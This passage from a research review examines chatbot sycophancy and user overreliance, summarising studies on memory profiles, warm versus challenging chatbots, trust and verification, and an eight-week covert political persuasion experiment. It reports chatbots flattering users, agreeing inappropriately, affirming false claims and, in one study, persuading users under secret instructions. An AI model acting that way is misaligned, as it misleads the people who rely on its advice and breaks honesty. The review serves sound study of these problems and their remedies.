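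The warm models were warm to every user, so the experiment doesn't test convergence. But it suggests that the danger of convergence depends on the user. A chatbot that matches a brusque engineer becomes more like the cold models, which lost little or no accuracy. One that matches a lonely, affectionate user becomes more like the warm models, and it may do so when the user is sad and most likely to get a wrong answer.

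### Memory, profiles and long conversations

Repeated use could make a chatbot more sycophantic if what it learns about a user makes it more likely to agree with her. For example, the woman with the cold might tell a chatbot that antibiotics always work for her. If the chatbot saves that as a fact about her, it may treat the false belief as a preference to respect in the next conversation.

Jain and colleagues studied this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the storyteller was at fault in any way. The models answered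 with no history, with a student's chats, or with a memory profile drawn from those chats.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
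| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Oddly, a short profile had a much larger effect on three of the models than the full conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information itself. Telling a model to tailor its advice to someone may lead it to speak well of her.

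The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of government policies reflected their own politics, a case that lies between style and stance. The chat history made a difference only when a student's views could be inferred from it. The explanations then moved towards those views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An explanation can shift like this without being false or endorsing an opinion, because the writer can choose which policy to describe and which of its benefits to mention.

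Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using somebody else's profile instead made little difference.

Length alone didn't have this effect. A very long conversation about science, math and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while an equally long one about a user's life raised it by about 2 points, even when it was a different user's life. Jain and colleagues had found that impersonal conversations made two of their models more agreeable, so the result may not hold for every model.

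More history did not lead to more agreement either. With both a profile and a long conversation by the same user, agreement rose by 3.5 points, half the increase with the profile alone. The conversation may have made the profile redundant or pushed it too far from the question.

These experiments show that a chatbot can become more agreeable when it has personal information. They don't show whether it keeps becoming more agreeable over months, because nobody compared the replies a user got in her second week with those in her tenth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave the models fixed conversations that didn't adapt to the models' replies, so they couldn't observe a spiral in which the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more certain, and her certainty draws out more agreement. The last step has some support. The computer scientist Daniel Khashabi told a reporter, in an article carried by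 the Butler Eagle, "The more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is."

Chatbots usually don't give in when a user repeats a false claim within one conversation, at least for plain facts. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which users kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed it in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of their responses, and some alternated between affirming and rejecting it. However, a false claim about geometry is much easier to resist than a one-sided account of a quarrel with a sister.

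In the experiments on repeated use, memory did little to make people feel closer to a chatbot or like it more. But if memory makes some chatbots more likely to agree with users, it could change the advice people get without their noticing any change in the relationship.

### Agreeable and challenging chatbots compared

People often enjoy a sycophantic chatbot more than a balanced one, and many choose it when they can. Braden Hall and William Hart studied what these users might lose, in a paper published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

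People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, felt more drawn to it and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts more fully. Hall and Hart interpret these longer, more developed messages as a sign of deeper thinking. They might be, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves.

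The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's wish for validation has shaped the chatbots, rather than the chatbots making people lazy thinkers. This fits OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up button, but the experiment can't establish it because it didn't vary the models' training. The default chatbot may also have agreed with people less than the validating one did and still had similar effects, because any chatbot that doesn't argue could be pleasant and undemanding to talk to.

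### Matching without agreeing

Developers can build a chatbot that sounds like its user and still tells her the truth. In McMahon's small experiment, a chatbot matched people's language while arguing against them throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three chatbots over three weeks that had the same style instructions but took different stances.

Without any personal information, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 0.2 to 47.9 per cent of replies. That range is far larger than the average effect of adding a profile, so how a developer trains a model probably matters more than whether it remembers the user. Claude 4.6 Opus's level of sycophancy hardly changed when it had a profile, and GPT 5.1's showed no significant change in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

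Some remedies apply to training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group and checking that the data don't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They leave open whether this would preserve both. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users like the model.

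Other remedies work during a conversation. A product could leave out a user's profile when she asks a factual question. According to Fortune (2026), a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. "Theyll kill this cold right" would become "Do antibiotics kill colds?", which has the same answer whoever is asking. Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent.

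A chatbot told to push back may also strongly challenge more users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme has a separate category for such replies. If the woman with the cold had written that antibiotics wouldn't help, the best reply would have been to agree with a simple "yep, ur right".

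## When trust becomes overreliance

A sycophantic answer does little harm until somebody acts on it. The woman with the cold might read that antibiotics will cure her and still return them to the pharmacy. She might also take them without thinking highly of the chatbot, because the pharmacy is closed.

Researchers separate trust from reliance. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is using what the agent provides. Overreliance is the error of using an answer that is wrong or worse than the user's own judgement. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting an answer that is right.

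### Extra acceptances and extra mistakes

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in a user's first month and gets 80 right. She accepts 85 of the answers and works out the other 15 herself. Six months later, she has grown fond of the chatbot and accepts 97 out of 100. It still gets only 80 right, so at least 17 of the answers she accepts must be wrong. How many of the 12 extra answers she accepts are wrong depends on how good she was at spotting errors in the first month.

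| Her first month | Wrong answers among the 85 | Wrong answers among the 97 | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects only wrong answers | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| She rejects 12 wrong answers and 3 right ones | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| She can't tell right from wrong | 17 | about 19 | about 2 |

The first two rows show the best case, in which all three answers she still rejects are wrong. The last row shows averages for the case in which she never learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

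Accepting more answers doesn't necessarily leave her worse off. Suppose she gets 60 per cent right on her own. If she can't tell good answers from bad, accepting 97 instead of 85 raises her total of correct answers from 77 to about 79, because the chatbot is right more often than she is. If the answers she used to reject were all wrong, the same change lowers her total from 89 to about 82.

Growing trust does little harm when the chatbot has become more accurate. If it improved to 96 right answers out of 100, a user could accept 97 and make only one mistake, and even a user who couldn't spot errors would accept only about four wrong answers. But if users accept more answers because the chatbot writes the way they do, its accuracy hasn't changed and they are just catching fewer of its errors.

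### Whether people notice bad advice

People can adjust how much they rely on a chatbot to suit its accuracy if someone tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

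When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful model, which was always right, 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent.

Reliance was also high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas the cumulative-convergence account suggests that it would build up. The researchers had chosen hard two-option questions, on which an earlier group averaged 47 per cent, slightly below chance. Someone asking a chatbot about her own job would have a better chance of noticing its errors. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, although they didn't vary how much the advisers flattered people.

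Users can also make more mistakes without relying on a chatbot more than before. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. Each student used a sycophantic version, which supported their misconceptions, for one program and a version that tended to correct them for the other. The students closed an average of 49 per cent of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the corrective version, but 5 per cent with the sycophantic version, which wasn't significantly better than doing nothing.

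The students relied on the two versions about equally often, and found them about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they overrelied on the sycophantic version for 47 per cent of their working time, and on the other for 3 per cent. Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one version was more agreeable. One student who had spent several turns on an irrelevant fix said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

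In the numerical example, this would be like accepting 85 answers in both months while the number of right answers fell from 80 to 50. In the second month she would accept at least 35 wrong answers without trusting the chatbot any more than before.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between ordinary chatbots. The researchers had students write down their theories before asking for help, which gave the sycophantic version more errors to agree with. A second model, which had access to the solutions, also identified the student's errors for both versions. Sycophancy did less to stop frequent chatbot users from improving their beliefs about the program. If familiarity mainly made people less careful, sycophancy should have affected these users more, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

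### Who checks the answers

A warm style can increase overreliance even when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

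Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. The chatbot's warmth made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers, but it wasn't a main factor in whether they checked. Warmth may therefore sway people who are unsure of an answer, whether or not they have looked it up. The researchers paid participants for each question they answered, so they had less reason to check than someone working out a dose of medicine.

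Trusting an adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, after talking to a human one, or without any advice. They judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, and also more sycophantic, but donation decisions were much the same in all three groups. This may be because people have firmer views about donating money than about physics.

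The kind of trust people have in a chatbot also matters to whether they rely on it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an AI's warmth and how far it tailored its replies to the user's situation. In every group, between 38 and 44 per cent of people switched from approval to rejection after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. If that holds elsewhere, a chatbot that seems kind and sincere won't necessarily get people to act on its advice unless it also seems competent.

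### Following personal advice

Outside the laboratory, many people say they act on a chatbot's advice after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The control group had received advice about their hobbies, and 59.5 per cent said they had followed it.

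These figures measure how often people followed the chatbot's advice, which isn't overreliance if the advice was good. A reviewing program replaced anything that looked harmful before participants saw it, and only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful anyway. Worryingly, though, people were hardly more cautious when more was at stake. They followed more than 60 per cent of the most consequential advice, and 62 per cent of those who considered their problem very severe did as the chatbot suggested. But participants were reporting their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because it sounded better than admitting they had ignored it.

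The advice didn't make people happier in the long run. People who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the two groups.

Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the advice may have suited people better. They found no clear link between overall sycophancy and following advice. People were more likely to follow advice from conversations containing more flattery, one kind of sycophancy, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who invite compliments may also be more inclined to take advice.

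Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines conversations with users who were not recruited for a study. The company randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. About 6 per cent asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or move abroad. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

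Users cause some of a chatbot's sycophancy by pushing back. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others, and people pushed back most often about relationships. In conversations about relationships, Claude usually has only the user's side of the story. A woman who insists that her sister started a quarrel may get Claude to agree, and then treat its answer as an outside opinion.

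In 22 per cent of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The real share is probably higher, because people don't list everyone they have asked. Some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. For them, the alternative to relying on a chatbot may be no advice at all, which makes it harder to say when they rely on it too much. Anthropic couldn't see what people did afterwards, so its figures measure how often users get sycophantic guidance but not how often they act on it.

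### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest field experiment on whether chatbots become very influential as users grow familiar with them found little sign of this, though we would expect it if trust built up strongly with use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

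For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside a survey.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily have been zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

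Much of the difference arises because people given the covert version received little persuasion. Four in ten of them never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention it, the relevant passages had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never saw an argument for the assigned side doubles the estimated covert effect, but it is still less than a fifth of the open one.

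Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first four weeks, before the covert persuasion began. This is modest evidence for the fourth premise, though the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and had no comparison group that didn't use it. People who trusted it more at that stage later moved further in the intended direction, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Even the larger shift was only a sixth of the shift that the open conversation produced.

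The open conversation also took place with a chatbot in a survey, not the one people had been using for three months, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need a long relationship with someone to change their mind. But the experiment can't show that trust has no effect on reliance, because the researchers didn't vary trust and hardly anyone was asking the chatbot what to think about basic income. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband invites influence in a way that someone planning a trip doesn't. The covert version also argued against people's views, and people may be less resistant to a sycophantic chatbot that supports them.

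### The proposed loop

A stronger version of the cumulative-convergence account would add a feedback loop. The chatbot converges on the user's style, and she comes to trust it. She then checks its answers less, relies on it more and uses it more often, which gives it more material for matching her style. Researchers have tested parts of this loop, but nobody seems to have followed the same users through the whole loop.

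| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Convergence raises trust | Tested in single conversations, with no reliable effect |
| Trust reduces checking | Prior trust is related to who checks, but researchers haven't varied trust to see |
| Less checking increases overreliance | Partly tested: without feedback, people follow bad advisers about as often as good ones |
| Reliance leads to further use | Not tested directly, though people are more willing to return to a chatbot that affirms them |
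| Further use increases convergence | Not measured over months, and it would require a memory for style |

Studies of repeated use suggest that reliance can be high without growing over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who talked to the neutral or challenging one, but those intentions didn't strengthen during the study.

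*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found signs that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check the results. Their worries about data safety also fell, from 5.9 to 4.9 out of 10. However, people can also become more trusting for good reasons. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognising that it made mistakes.

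The last two links may also not hold. People whose chatbot covertly argued with them for eight weeks trusted it about as much as the control group did, but they found it more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

The loop might not amplify convergence much. Suppose, hypothetically, that an increase of one standard deviation at any stage raises the next stage by 0.3 standard deviations. After all five links, the initial increase in convergence would add only 0.3⁵, or about 0.002 standard deviations, to convergence. The loop would grow without limit only if the five effects multiplied to at least 1. This calculation assumes that each stage affects only the next one, which is probably too simple, since a user who likes a chatbot may use it more whether or not she follows its advice.

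### Remedies that act on reliance

Telling people the right answer afterwards was the most effective remedy in these experiments. It cut the success of a consistently wrong adviser from 48 to 21 per cent. Users seldom get such feedback on advice about their marriages, and when they do, it may come years later.

Giving people access to other sources is easier, but it didn't eliminate overreliance in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. People who consulted a second AI tended to get more answers right, while those who used ordinary web search didn't. However, the researchers had planted the first chatbot's errors, so the second wasn't especially likely to repeat them. Outside the experiment, two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

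A product can also prompt users to stop and think before accepting an answer. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* reports that such prompts can get people to reason for themselves in short, controlled sessions. The prompts might most help people who check occasionally, since those who never check may click past them and those who always check don't need them. Some of the people who always checked in the tigress experiment were already relying on the chatbot too little, because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for it.

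A chatbot that marks its uncertain answers could help users choose which ones to check. Suppose it marks 25 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and these include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A user who checks those 25 carefully and accepts the rest is left with only five wrong answers. If the marks were random, the 25 would include about five wrong answers, and she would accept the other 15. The benefit depends on whether the chatbot marks the answers that are most likely to be wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* cites a survey that found that displays of confidence often affect reliance in unexpected ways.

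Explanations can also backfire. The same paper describes experiments in which explanations increased reliance on incorrect recommendations, and a medical case in which fuller explanations raised both trust and overreliance. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. An explanation probably helps when users can see its flaws, and otherwise just makes the answer more convincing.

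Teaching people about chatbots has had some success. In the tigress experiment, participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped people resist political persuasion. Warning labels about flattery have been less effective. They lowered trust slightly but did not noticeably weaken the chatbot's influence.

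Developers can also reduce the number of bad answers users might accept. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back, and it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The two models differed in many other ways, so the company couldn't say how much the new training contributed. Letting users choose a less agreeable chatbot is unlikely to achieve as much, because most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic one.

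Researchers have tested most remedies for overreliance in single sessions, so it isn't clear whether the effects last. A reminder to check answers might work in the first week but be ignored by the tenth. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends recording how often people click on sources and ask follow-up questions, because heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign even when other measures look fine. If the user who once worked out 15 answers in 100 herself now works out only three, that change would show up in such a record before any of the 17 mistakes had harmed her.
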